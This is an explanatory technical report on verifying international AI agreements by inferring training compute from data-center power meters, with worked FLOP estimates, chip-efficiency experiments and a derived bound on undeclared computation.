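# Inferring AI Training Activity from Data-Center Power and Cooling Measurements

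## What can be measured in a declared data center, and why?

Several proposed international agreements would limit the training of AI systems. Such limits require a way to check what data centers are doing, and one way is to measure their electricity use. AI chips use electricity to compute and release it as heat, and instruments outside the chips can record both the power entering a building and the heat leaving it. Inferring training activity means using these measurements to work out what computation the chips performed.

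The operator runs the data center and controls its hardware and software. The verifier is an outside party, such as an international agency, that checks whether the data center keeps to the agreement. A declared data center is one the operator has disclosed to the verifier, along with an account of the computation it runs (the declared work). Finding undisclosed sites is a separate problem that relies on satellites, supply-chain records and informants.

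### Training, inference and thresholds

An AI model consists mostly of numbers called parameters. Training adjusts them, and inference uses the finished model to produce outputs. Inference in a language model has two stages: prefill, when the chips process the whole prompt at once, and decode, when they generate the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Memory speed limits decode more than arithmetic speed does, so prefill draws more power (Scher and Thiergart, 2024, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*). Training and inference can run on the same chips and consist of the same basic arithmetic, so telling them apart from outside takes some effort.

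Rules on AI training usually set thresholds in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ FLOP. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The order also covered computing clusters with fast internal networking and a peak rate above 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster with a peak rate of exactly 10²⁰ would need a million seconds, or about 11.6 days, to perform 10²⁶ operations at that rate. At 50% utilization, meaning that the workload achieves half the peak rate, it would need a little over three weeks.

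Nobody outside the companies could check such figures. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed the EU, US and UK arrangements and found that all of them relied on self-reported compute, with no independent technical means of confirming it. Self-reporting may be enough for domestic regulation of cooperative firms, but it is a weak basis for an agreement between rival states, where a party that cheats might gain a strategic lead. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, distinguish between declarations that describe a computation falsely and declarations that leave one out. Omissions are harder to detect from documents. If an operator accurately declared nine-tenths of its work, checking that declaration would not reveal the missing tenth. To detect it, the verifier needs a measure of total computation that does not come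 from the operator.

### Amount, kind and match

A verifier with a power meter might want to know how much computation ran, what kind it was, or whether it matched the declaration, and each question requires different evidence.

The verifier can estimate the amount of computation in FLOP by dividing total energy use by a rough figure for the energy per operation. To identify the kind of work, the verifier has to look at how power draw changes over time, because large training runs repeat a cycle about once a second and their power rises and falls with it. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) finds that, under its worst-case assumptions, a detailed power trace adds no information about the amount of computation beyond the energy total, although it may help identify the kind.

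To check measurements against the declaration, the verifier also has to predict how much power the declared work would have drawn. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) studies this problem on a single chip, using recordings that include training hidden inside declared inference.

Three halls could each use 100 MWh in a day while doing different work. One serves a chatbot, another trains a small medical model as declared, and the third trains a large general model that its operator has falsely declared as a small medical one. Their energy totals can't distinguish them. A power trace sampled often enough might distinguish the chatbot hall from the two that train. To expose the false declaration, the verifier would have to know how much energy the small model should have needed, or what pattern its training should have left in the trace.

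### From the grid connection to the chip

*Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga et al., 2026) describes how electricity moves through a Meta site of about 150 MW. The site houses about 83,000 of Nvidia's GB200 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do the AI computation. It has five buildings of around 30 MW, each with four data halls, and each hall has three main switchboards. Grid power goes through voltage conversion to a main switchboard, then through smaller switchboards to power panels, which feed the racks. Power supplies in each rack convert alternating current to direct current for the chips.

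A verifier could place a meter at any of these points. The chip counts below for switchboards and panels follow from the site's totals and Meta's power budget per rack.

| Metering point | Approximate capacity | AI chips behind it | What else the reading includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | 150 MW | 83,000 | Cooling, networking, storage, conversion losses |
| Main switchboard | 3 MW | 1,400 on average | A share of the cooling, plus network and support racks |
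| Power panel | 197.5 kW | At most 144 | Other equipment in the same racks, cooling racks |
| Rack | 49 kW | 36 | Ordinary processors, network cards, switches, fans |
| Single chip | About 1 kW | 1 | Memory packaged with the chip |

The farther a meter is from the chips, the more of its reading comes from things other than AI computation. Meta set aside 300 kW of each main switchboard's 3 MW for cooling and other mechanical systems, but summer demand exceeded the planned level for short periods. A reading at the grid connection can therefore rise on a hot afternoon even when the chips' workload hasn't changed. The network that links the chips takes another 8 to 9% of the site's power. Even at the rack, the GPUs account for only a little over 70% of the power drawn.

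Metering closer to the chips removes these errors but requires many more meters. Baker and colleagues note that a few standard electricity meters might cover a whole data center, whereas precise readings from every chip could require modifying servers and installing thousands of devices. The obvious compromise is one meter per rack or per panel. Meta's site would need 60 meters to cover every main switchboard, or about 2,300 to cover every compute rack.

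Racks already contain circuits that measure power. At Meta, a metering circuit in each rack's power supply passes on a reading every 100 milliseconds, a processor averages these readings over one second, and the monitoring system logs the result every few seconds. Ardestani and colleagues compared the logged values with measurements from an oscilloscope on the rack's input and from separate sensors at the power panel. The logged values were consistently higher than both. The likely causes are differences in averaging and a deliberately cautious design, since readings that are too low could lead an operator to overload a circuit.

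Meta could not put an oscilloscope on every rack, and the panel sensors measure only the combined power of several racks. So its engineers kept the power-supply readings and used the panel sensors to correct them. The two matched most closely when the engineers took the 70th percentile of each minute's readings instead of the maximum.

The error led Meta to waste capacity, but a verifier would risk making false accusations, because readings that are too high imply computation that never took place. The verifier could not simply adopt Meta's correction, which fits particular equipment and comes from the operator's own comparison.

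### Sampling rate and averaging window

Suppose a hall's draw alternates between 10 MW and 6 MW, with half a second at each level. A billing meter that records energy every 15 minutes will log 2 MWh per interval, an average of 8 MW. A hall with a constant draw of 8 MW would produce the same record, even though the first hall goes through 900 full swings in each interval. A meter that reads power ten times a second would show the swings, logging five values near 10 MW, then five near 6 MW.

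The fast readings also add up to 2 MWh over 15 minutes, so the billing meter works just as well for estimating the amount of computation. It is less useful for identifying the kind of computation, because its readings show only slow patterns, such as the daily rise and fall in demand from users.

A meter's sampling rate is how often it gives a reading, and its averaging window is the length of time each reading covers. According to *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), averaging a power swing of frequency f over τ seconds multiplies its recorded size by |sin(πfτ)/(πfτ)|. For a swing that repeats once a second, a window of 0.1 seconds preserves 98% of its size and a window of 0.5 seconds preserves 64%. A one-second window preserves none, because each window contains exactly one complete cycle.

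Sampling too slowly causes a different error, called aliasing. A meter needs more than two readings per cycle to record a swing at its true frequency. With one reading a second, a swing at 0.9 hertz (cycles per second) looks like a slower one at 0.1 hertz. Detection can still work with some distortion. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, a meter was good enough if it took at least two readings a second and averaged each over no more than half a second.

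Meta's rack logs fall short of that. Averaging over one second cancels out a one-second cycle, and logging an entry every few seconds is too slow to follow the cycle anyway. Meta's engineers considered using power telemetry to respond to sudden dips during training, but found its time resolution too coarse. The metering circuits update ten times a second, so the limit comes from the averaging and logging, and a verifier's own meter need not have it. Kimpson and colleagues expect a realistic meter to sit at the rack or the facility's input and take about ten readings a second, compared with ten million for laboratory probes on a chip's supply cable.

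### Who controls the instrument

Chips also report measurements of their own activity, known as telemetry. Nvidia's H100, an earlier AI chip, has counters for the floating-point operations it performs, the data it moves and the power it draws. These readings are more detailed than any a verifier could get from a sensor attached to a cable, and the operation count would show almost directly how much computation the chip had done.

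But telemetry reaches the verifier through the operator's firmware and software. Ansari considers the existing counters the weakest of the available designs for metering computation against an adversary, because engineers built them for debugging, not to resist tampering. Better security inside the chip might solve this, but Baker and colleagues are wary because individual researchers with small budgets have broken the hardware security of leading companies. Manufacturers also usually cannot repair a flaw in silicon after production, so a serious one could mean replacing millions of chips.

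The operator cannot rewrite an off-chip meter's readings in software. The verifier can choose the meter's specification, clamp it around an input cable at an existing site and seal it against tampering. Kimpson and colleagues consider this independence from the operator the main attraction of power measurement.

The operator still controls everything behind the meter, including which jobs run, when they run, and any batteries or filters between the chips and the cable. The verifier also has to rule out power that bypasses the meter. Baker and colleagues mention hidden cables and unmetered backup generators, and suggest inspecting the site and comparing the metered power with the building's cooling equipment and heat output. Operators, for their part, fear that a foreign sensor might also be used for spying. Baker and colleagues propose simple, open designs that both sides examine, with inspectors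 reading the logs on site under the operator's supervision, as nuclear inspectors already do.

Much of the research does not yet use measurements from external power meters. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* took its energy figures from on-chip sensors, and acknowledges that a real verifier would read a meter retrofitted to the power feed. Kimpson and colleagues modeled the facility's power instead of recording it. They write that claims about what reaches the external meter are predictions until somebody measures at the device and at that meter simultaneously.

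### Proposals for power monitoring

Power measurement has been common in verification proposals for some years. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight plans for international AI agreements. Five would monitor power consumption to find hidden facilities, and four would use off-chip devices to check the activity of known ones.

In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) proposed the simplest approach, in which a verifier installs meters or an intelligence service obtains data from the grid, and analysts convert the energy use into an approximate number of FLOP. They warned that coarse readings might catch only large violations and that the conversion needed more research. An operator could also mask its consumption or put the data center inside a power plant.

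Scher and Thiergart considered classifying the kind of work a data center does from outside measurements such as power draw and network traffic. They suspected that a determined state could defeat this method with little sacrifice, for example by making training resemble inference and accepting a 20% slowdown. Ansari cites classifiers that recognized AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs in cooperative settings, but adds that nobody had systematically tested them against deliberate disguise.

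Scher and Thiergart proposed giving an inspector temporary access to the operator's code, so that the verifier would not have to recognize every possible workload. The inspector would confirm that the chips were running an approved workload, record its power draw as a baseline, and afterwards check only that the readings stayed close to it. But the inspector must return whenever the software changes substantially, and must be sure that the code shown is the code that runs. Scher and Thiergart did not know how stable such baselines would be over time.

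Baker and colleagues describe in detail how compute accounting would work, with the verifier comparing the computation needed for the declared work with the total the chips performed. One way to do this is to count active chip-hours. Suppose an operator declares a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP on chips with a peak rate of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. At 50% utilization, the run should take about 556,000 chip-hours. If the meters show 800,000 active chip-hours, about 244,000 are unexplained. The cause may be innocent, because an operator with inefficient software would produce the same gap. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could offer such operators technical help.

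The verifier could instead estimate operations from power, multiplying the draw at each moment by the chips' efficiency and summing over time. But this estimate can exceed an honest declaration, because chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, an operator declares 10²⁵ FLOP while its chips perform 1.5 × 10²⁵. The extra 0.5 × 10²⁵ might come from repeated calculations or a concealed run. Baker and colleagues also describe checking each chip-hour against the physical signature that the declared work should produce, though an operator might find a way to compress the work and keep the signature.

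Chip utilization varies from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the workload and the hardware, and they saw "no simple way to deduce an AI chip's rate of computation" even with good measurements. They judged off-chip methods best suited to agreements that can tolerate a small fraction of undeclared computation.

In April 2026, Ansari rated power monitoring as ready only for coarse detection and noted that no published study had quantified its rate of false alarms, in which training is detected when none is taking place. Six months later, Kimpson and colleagues published detection rates for simulated data centers at a fixed false-alarm rate of 1%.

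## How much computation does a given amount of electricity buy?

A chip draws some power even when it performs no operations, and draws more as it performs more operations per second. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* expresses this as P = rF + P₀, where P is the power in watts, F the number of operations per second, r the energy per operation, and P₀ the overhead. The overhead measured at a single chip is mainly the chip's idle power, while a meter at the grid connection also includes cooling and the site's other equipment.

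Energy is power added up over time. If E is the metered energy, E₀ the overhead energy and C the number of operations, then E = rC + E₀, with r now an average over the whole period. Rearranging gives the formula a verifier would use:

C = (E − E₀) / r

The verifier subtracts the overhead and divides the rest by the energy per operation. On recent AI chips, that energy is often around a picojoule (pJ), a trillionth of a joule. At 1 pJ per operation, a kilowatt-hour is enough for 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations.

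The value of r has to exclude any power the verifier has already subtracted. In one of the paper's experiments, an A100 (an Nvidia chip from 2020) multiplied matrices of 16-bit zeros. It used 1.16 pJ per operation in total, or 0.77 pJ after subtracting idle power. A verifier who subtracted idle power and then divided by 1.16 pJ would be removing idle power twice, and would miss about a third of the operations.

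On the A100, power rose almost linearly with the operation rate across matrix multiplications of different sizes, as long as arithmetic was the bottleneck. But other kinds of work follow lines with different slopes, so a chip has no single value of r.

Counting chip-hours offers a second route to the same number:

C = N × F_peak × u × t

Here N is the number of chips, F_peak is each chip's peak rate, u is the utilization and t is the running time. The formula doesn't include energy, and the quantity that is hard to estimate is now u instead of r.

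### A worked example

Suppose that each of the 83,000 GB200 chips at Meta's 150 MW site has a peak rate of 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and that a training run achieves 40% of it. The cluster then performs 83,000 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 8.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 1.2 million seconds, or about 14 days. At 150 MW, the run uses 50 GWh (1.8 × 10¹⁴ joules), or 1.8 pJ per FLOP.

That figure includes all of the site's electricity in the training run's energy use. Ardestani and colleagues initially planned for a limit of 960 W per chip. At that limit, the chips would together draw about 80 MW, a little over half of the site's total. The chips would then use 27 of the 50 GWh, or 0.96 pJ per FLOP, and the other 23 GWh would be overhead.

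An error in the overhead estimate directly changes the computation estimate. If the verifier estimated overhead at 50 MW instead of 70 MW, the same meter reading would imply about 1.25 × 10²⁶ FLOP. An operator that had honestly declared 10²⁶ FLOP would then appear to be hiding an additional 25%.

### Checking the peak rate

Nvidia's product page lists 360 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a system of 72 GB200 chips using BF16, a 16-bit number format common in training. That is 5 × 10¹⁵ per chip, twice the assumed rate of 2.5 × 10¹⁵.

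The difference comes from sparsity. If half of the numbers in a matrix are zeros arranged in a fixed pattern, the chip can skip them, and manufacturers count the skipped operations as if the chip had performed them. Ordinary training uses dense matrices, which don't allow this. In slides from Hot Chips, a conference on processor design, Nvidia (2024) lists half as many operations per clock cycle for dense matrices as for sparse ones. So 2.5 × 10¹⁵ is the right figure for dense BF16. A verifier who used the product page's figure with 40% utilization would calculate that the cluster performed 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 14 days.

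Independent measurements that could settle such questions also need checking. *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture* (2025) reports 3.85 × 10¹⁵ operations per second for the closely related B200 in FP8, an 8-bit format. Nvidia's technical overview of its recent chips gives 5 × 10¹⁵ for this generation. The paper also reports 3.03 × 10¹⁵ for the older H200, which is above the dense peak of 2 × 10¹⁵ that Nvidia gives for that generation. At least some of the paper's figures are therefore not plain dense rates.

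The next table varies the utilization and the number format and keeps the site's draw at 150 MW. The FP8 and FP4 (4-bit) rows use Nvidia's dense peaks of 5 × 10¹⁵ and 10 × 10¹⁵.

| Format and utilization | Days for 10²⁶ FLOP | Electricity for 10²⁶ FLOP | Site energy per FLOP | FLOP from 50 GWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16, 30% | 18.6 | 67 GWh | 2.4 pJ | 0.75 × 10²⁶ |
| BF16, 40% | 13.9 | 50 GWh | 1.8 pJ | 1.0 × 10²⁶ |
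| BF16, 50% | 11.2 | 40 GWh | 1.4 pJ | 1.25 × 10²⁶ |
| FP8, 40% | 7.0 | 25 GWh | 0.9 pJ | 2.0 × 10²⁶ |
| FP4, 40% | 3.5 | 13 GWh | 0.45 pJ | 4.0 × 10²⁶ |

An electricity reading of 50 GWh could mean anywhere from 0.75 × 10²⁶ to 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, even if we know which chips the site has, how many there are and how much power it draws. Whether the operator has crossed a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP depends on how it used the chips.

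The lower rows probably overstate the gain from small formats, because real training rarely gets the full benefit. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) describes software for training mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. Such models need little arithmetic for their size but a lot of data movement. A model with 1.2 trillion parameters, trained on 512 Nvidia B300 chips using FP8 for large multiplications, reached 0.86 × 10¹⁵ useful FLOP per second per chip, about 17% of the FP8 peak. If FP8 runs typically achieve half the utilization of BF16 runs, the doubled peak doesn't change the estimate. But a verifier can't assume that they do, because a different or better-optimized model might get much closer to the peak.

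### Why energy per operation varies

Chips represent bits as voltages, and changing a bit means charging or discharging a tiny capacitance. The power this takes is αCV²f. C now stands for the total capacitance of the circuits, α for the share of it that switches in each clock cycle, V for the supply voltage and f for the clock frequency. A chip that completes n operations per cycle performs nf operations per second. Dividing power by rate gives the energy per operation:

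r = αCV² / n

At a fixed voltage, the energy per operation does not depend on clock frequency, because a faster clock draws more power but completes proportionally more operations. It does depend on the voltage, the number format, the data values and where the data come from. The operator controls all four, and a power meter does not measure them.

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* tested how much each of these factors matters by having an A100 multiply square matrices with 2,048 rows. Each multiplication takes 2 × 2,048³ operations, or about 17 billion, so the exact count was known without relying on the chip to report it. The tests covered all 60 combinations of five number formats, two memory arrangements and six kinds of data.

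| Factor | Range tested | Highest energy per operation ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | 32-bit floating point to 8-bit integers | 13.5 |
| Data values | Patterns that flip every bit to all zeros | 1.88 |
| Data location (locality) | Main memory to on-chip cache | 1.04 |
| Voltage and clock | Not tested | About 1.5 (assumed) |

The least efficient combination used 19.5 pJ per operation and the most efficient used 0.786 pJ, a 25-fold difference. This is close to the product of the three measured factors, 26.5, so the factors act almost independently. Multiplying by the assumed voltage factor would widen the range to about 40-fold.

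**Number format.** Shorter numbers need smaller circuits, and a chip can process more of them per cycle. On the A100, the 32-bit multiplications also ran on general-purpose cores, while shorter formats used tensor cores, which are specialized for multiplying matrices, so the gap is larger than number length alone would produce. Few operators would train a large model in the most energy-intensive format, so the factor of 13.5 overstates the uncertainty in practice. Once the verifier knows that the work ran in 16-bit floating point, the range narrows to 1.10–2.19 pJ, but an operator could still hide undeclared work within that twofold range.

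**Data values.** A circuit that multiplies zeros over and over uses less energy because few of its bits change. The experimenters' most demanding pattern alternated between two numbers that differ in every bit. Random numbers and imitations of ordinary model data used nearly as much energy. Multiplying all-zero matrices used the least, but it computes nothing useful.

Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues found a similar effect in an earlier experiment, *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (2022). They ran the same 64-bit matrix multiplication on an A100 with different contents, and the chip's power draw varied by up to 67%. It depended on both the values in the matrix and their positions. Tao and colleagues observed the consequences in newer hardware, where the time a multiplication takes depends on the numbers in it, and very large multiplications reach the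 chip's power limit and slow its clock.

**Data movement.** The factor of 1.04 for locality is small because matrix multiplication reuses its data far more than other work does. Each number in a 2,048-row matrix is used in 2,048 multiplications, so the energy needed to fetch it is spread over all of them.

Decode, the stage of inference that generates tokens one at a time, is the important case. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) estimates the energy of inference on H100-class chips using 0.52 pJ per 16-bit FLOP and 11.68 pJ for each bit moved to or from main memory. Reading one 16-bit parameter uses 187 pJ, as much as 360 FLOPs. To generate a token for a single user, the chip reads each parameter and performs one multiplication and one addition with it, which comes to about 94 pJ per FLOP, including the memory read. If the chip serves 256 users at once, it performs 512 FLOPs for each parameter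 it reads, and the energy falls to about 0.9 pJ per FLOP.

Two data-center halls could use the same amount of electricity for computation while one performs a hundred times as many operations as the other. A verifier who applied the number of operations per unit of electricity typical of training to a lightly used chatbot would greatly overestimate its computation.

The experimenters could not measure the effect of voltage because the data center that hosted the A100 did not let them fix the chip's clock speed. They instead assumed that the supply voltage can vary by 10% either way, which gives a factor of (1.1/0.9)², or about 1.5. The best evidence on this point from a large site is Meta's study of how much performance its chips lose under lower power limits.

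### What a power limit does

A GPU that reaches its power limit lowers its clock speed, and usually its voltage, to stay below it. Ardestani and colleagues used simulations of large training runs to estimate the effect on the GB200. The last column below is calculated from their figures, assuming each chip draws as much power as its limit allows.

| Power limit | Power compared with 1,200 W | Performance compared with 1,200 W | Energy per operation compared with 1,200 W |
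|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 W | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 W | 83% | 95% | 88% |
| 900 W | 75% | 88% | 85% |

Cutting the power limit by the first 200 W reduces performance only slightly, but cutting it by another 100 W reduces performance more than the first 200 W did. The effect also depends on the workload. Memory bandwidth stayed the same between 1,200 W and 1,000 W but was 15% lower at 800 W. The limit hardly affected multiplications with fewer than about 1,500 operations per byte of data, because they were not fully using the arithmetic circuits.

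Meta's best setting for the site as a whole was close to 1,000 W per chip, although the chip itself used less energy per operation at 900 W. The best setting for the site was higher because each additional chip also needs its share of the network and other equipment, which uses the same power at either setting. With a fixed supply of electricity, a site built around 1,000 W chips would do 9% more computation than one built around 1,200 W chips, while a site built around 900 W chips would do 6% more than the 1,200 W site. After installing the hardware, Meta found that it could raise its limit from 960 W to 1,020 W, which improved performance by 2 to 3%.

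An operator can change a chip's power limit in software. A verifier who calibrated at 1,200 W and didn't know that the operator had moved to 900 W would underestimate the computation by about 15%. This error is small compared with the effect of number format, but it would not average out across the site because it would affect every chip in the same direction.

### Newer chips

The A100 was already several generations old when those experiments took place. Nvidia's published figures show roughly what has changed since. Dividing a chip's maximum power by its dense peak rate gives its energy per operation at full power and 100% utilization.

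| Chip generation | Maximum power | BF16 | FP8 | FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100, H200) | 700 W | 0.70 pJ | 0.35 pJ | Not supported |
| Blackwell (GB200) | 1,200 W | 0.48 pJ | 0.24 pJ | 0.12 pJ |
| Blackwell Ultra (GB300) | 1,400 W | 0.56 pJ | 0.28 pJ | 0.09 pJ |

Real training uses more energy per operation than the ideal figure. In the Meta cluster example, 40% utilization at 960 W gave 0.96 pJ per BF16 operation, twice the ideal. A newer chip isn't always more efficient for a given format. Blackwell Ultra has a higher power limit than Blackwell but the same peak rate in BF16 and FP8, because its designers improved FP4 performance instead.

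The ranking of formats also changes between chip generations. On the A100, 8-bit integers were the fastest format and used the least energy per operation, so an operator hoping to hide as many operations as possible would naturally choose them. Nvidia's specifications list 720 × 10¹⁵ integer operations per second for a 72-chip GB200 system but only 24 × 10¹⁵ for its successor, the GB300, while the FP8 rate is the same for both. Factors measured on the A100 therefore can't simply be scaled to newer hardware, and somebody would have to repeat the 60-combination experiment for each type of chip.

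The verifier also needs a reliable inventory of the chips. Ardestani and colleagues calculated that 150 MW could support 108,000 H100s or 86,000 GB200s at 960 W, and that the GB200s would deliver 1.9 times the total performance. If an operator secretly replaced the H100s with GB200s, computation could nearly double while electricity use might not change.

### Operations executed and operations needed

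A chip uses energy for every operation it executes, whether or not training requires that operation, so we can only estimate executed operations from a power reading. Developers usually state the size of a training run as the number of operations it requires in principle. A common rule is to count six FLOP per parameter per token of training data, two for the forward pass through the model and four for the backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change.

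Training systems that save memory by recomputing intermediate results execute more operations. If a system repeats the entire forward calculation, it executes eight FLOP per parameter per token instead of six. A run that would need 10²⁶ FLOP without recomputation then executes about 1.33 × 10²⁶.

In a test by Tao and colleagues, recomputing every block of the model reduced peak memory use by about a quarter and throughput by about a fifth. At constant power, that slowdown would raise the energy used per useful operation by about 25%. The rate they report for their largest model counts only useful operations, so it excludes the recomputation the chips were also doing.

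The two counts can also differ by a much larger factor. *Exceeding the Numerical and Performance Characteristics of IEEE-754 SGEMM* (2026) describes a way to imitate 32-bit multiplication on a GB200 by splitting each number into three BF16 parts and multiplying the parts in all nine combinations. The chip executes about nine times as many multiplications but finishes in less than half the time, because its BF16 circuits are so much faster. For larger matrices, it performs about 40% more useful operations per unit of energy, and roughly thirteen times as many executed operations.

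An agreement would have to specify whether its threshold counts the operations executed or only those the training needs. Executed operations are closer to what a meter can measure, but an operator could exceed the limit through inefficient software without training a larger model. Needed operations are a better indicator of the model, but converting a power reading into them requires knowledge of the training method. The agreement should also specify number formats, since 10²⁶ operations in FP4 and 10²⁶ in BF16 differ greatly in energy use and precision.

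### A test with two GPUs

In 2026, a researcher built and attacked a small version of such an estimator. The test hardware was a workstation with two V100s, Nvidia chips older than the A100, joined by a fast link. Without access to the training code, the estimator used the chips' power draw, their memory activity and the amount of data passing between them. These readings all came from the chips' own telemetry, so the experiment tested the conversion from power to FLOP but not whether an outside meter could supply good enough readings.

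The first version followed the same logic as the formula above. It subtracted idle energy, a fixed overhead for running any job, and estimates of the energy used by memory and link traffic, then divided the remainder by an energy per FLOP. The researcher obtained these constants by running 88 training programs of known size ten times each. The programs differed in model width, model depth and batch size (the amount of data processed in one step), among other things. The researcher repeatedly calibrated the estimator on two-thirds of the programs and tested it on the rest.

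The median error was 15.1%. Removing the memory and link measurements reduced it to 12.9%, which suggests that power alone provided most of the useful information. This might not hold for more varied programs, because all 88 were training runs in 16-bit format that kept both chips busy at least 80% of the time. Memory traffic would probably matter more if some had run inference. A small neural network that used all the signals and each job's duration reduced the error to 10.4%.

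The researcher then tested tricks a dishonest operator might use, excluding any that more than doubled the chip time. Three six-second pauses made the monitoring software record one training run as four separate jobs. Very large batches and unusual settings for the model's attention mechanism pushed some estimates well outside the normal range. Lowering the power limit, even to 100 W, had no noticeable effect beyond the estimator's ordinary error.

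The strongest attack raised the median error to about 25%, and in the worst case the estimator underestimated the computation by 41%. An error that large would make a run of 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP appear to be about 0.94 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is below a 10²⁶ threshold. The neural-network version of the estimator was the most accurate on workloads that weren't disguised, but it was also the easiest to fool.

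These attacks changed only a few settings, and none changed the number format, which had the largest effect on the A100. The same researcher designed both the estimator and the attacks, under time pressure. A state with a team of engineers could probably do better than 41%.

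## How tightly does metered energy limit undeclared computation?

The attacks on the two-GPU estimator show how far one researcher could push its errors, but an agreement also needs a figure that holds against tricks nobody has tried yet. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham derive such a figure, β, which is an upper limit on the hidden computation that a power reading cannot rule out, as a fraction of the machine's capacity. If β is 0.1, up to a tenth of the machine's capacity could have gone to undeclared work without making the reading look suspicious.

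For an A100, the calculated worst case is 1.16, which is more than the whole machine. Several further checks and assumptions reduce it to 0.059.

### Why one reading fits many workloads

The energy a chip uses for computation is the number of operations multiplied by the energy per operation, and the operator controls both. A verifier who knows only the total energy can therefore work out only a range for the number of operations. For example, an A100 doing 16-bit matrix multiplication uses between 1.10 and 2.19 pJ per operation, depending mostly on the numbers in the matrices. If it used one megajoule on this computation, it performed between 4.6 × 10¹⁷ and 9.1 × 10¹⁷ operations.

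A longer observation period averages out the meter's random errors, but it doesn't narrow the range of computation consistent with the metered energy. The operator can keep using operations that take more or less energy for as long as the verifier watches.

Running times may not help either. Tao and colleagues review tests in which changing the values in a matrix changed a chip's power by almost 40%. In the main A100 tests, the average running time stayed the same to the microsecond. They also point out that in an experiment by Bhalachandra and colleagues, the chip ran about 4% faster on the matrices for which it drew much less power. A verifier would have been wrong to infer less computation from the lower power.

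Baker and colleagues describe what a verifier can infer from a reading as a "menu of options." Each option pairs a kind of workload, such as one kind of training or a certain kind of inference, with the number of operations the chip would have performed if it ran that workload. The operator then has to show results that match one of the options.

This leaves a loophole if the chips differ. In a simplified example from Baker and colleagues, one server can do 100 FLOP of workload A or 200 of workload B, and another can do 200 of A or 100 of B. The operator claims to run the 100-FLOP workload on each server but runs the 200-FLOP one instead. This produces enough results to back up its claims, plus another 200 FLOP of undeclared computation. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring operators to assign work to servers efficiently, which honest operators would want to do anyway.

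### The energy limit

The derivation of β assumes that the meter is accurate and that the declared work ran. The remaining question is how much other work could have run alongside it.

| Symbol | Meaning | A100 value |
|---|---|---|
| T | Length of the observation period | Cancels out |
| F_peak | Peak rate in the declared number format | 312 × 10¹² operations per second |
| C_max | Capacity: F_peak × T | – |
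| C_declared, C_hidden | Declared and hidden operations | – |
| h | Share of capacity that declared work fills: C_declared / C_max | The operator chooses |
| r_low, r_high | Lowest and highest energy per declared operation | 1.10 and 2.19 pJ |
| r_hidden | Lowest energy per hidden operation | 0.51 pJ |
| ΔP₀ | Highest overhead power minus lowest | 41.2 W |
| γ | Peak rate in the hidden work's format ÷ F_peak | 2 |

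The metered energy E has three parts, where r_declared is the actual average energy per declared operation and E₀ is the overhead energy:

E = r_declared × C_declared + r_hidden × C_hidden + E₀

The verifier knows E and C_declared but none of the other quantities. An honest operator could have had high overhead and data that took a lot of energy to process, so the verifier has to accept any reading up to r_high × C_declared plus the highest possible overhead. Only high readings are suspicious, because hidden work always adds energy.

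A dishonest operator would therefore make the declared work as cheap as possible, keep overhead to a minimum and spend the savings on hidden work:

C_hidden ≤ [(r_high − r_low) × C_declared + ΔP₀ × T] / r_hidden

Dividing by C_max turns this into a fraction of capacity, and T cancels:

energy limit = h × (r_high − r_low) / r_hidden + ΔP₀ / (r_hidden × F_peak)

The energy limit rises with h because more declared work makes its energy use more uncertain, and that uncertainty can hide more undeclared work.

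### The time limit

Hidden work also needs time on the chip. The declared work takes up at least a fraction h of the period, even at the chip's peak rate, which leaves at most 1 − h for anything else. If the hidden work uses a format that runs γ times as fast, then:

time limit = (1 − h) × γ

The time limit falls as h rises. Hidden work has to satisfy both limits, so β is the smaller of the two. β peaks where the two limits are equal. The operator chooses h, so the verifier has to plan for that peak.

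### The worst case on an A100

r_low and r_high come from the 16-bit floating-point results of the experiment with 60 kinds of matrix multiplication. For the overhead, the researchers measured idle power 25 times, with the chip in five states. Idle power ranged from 62.9 W on a cold chip to 96.2 W just after a heavy job. Allowing 5% for sensor error widened the range to 59.8–101.0 W, a difference of 41.2 W.

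To find r_hidden, the researchers ran a fixed amount of declared work in each ten-second window and left the chip idle for the rest. They then filled more and more of the idle time with multiplications of 8-bit zeros, which use the least energy of any available operation. Each multiplication added 0.53 pJ to the energy the chip would have used anyway. The researchers took 0.51 pJ as the figure, the lower end of the statistical margin, to avoid understating what an operator could hide.

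With these values, (r_high − r_low) / r_hidden is 1.09 / 0.51, or 2.14. The overhead term is 41.2 / (0.51 × 312), or 0.26. The energy limit is therefore 2.14h + 0.26, and the time limit is 2 − 2h.

| Capacity filled by declared work (h) | Energy limit | Time limit | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.26 | 2.00 | 0.26 |
| 20% | 0.69 | 1.60 | 0.69 |
| 42% | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 60% | 1.54 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
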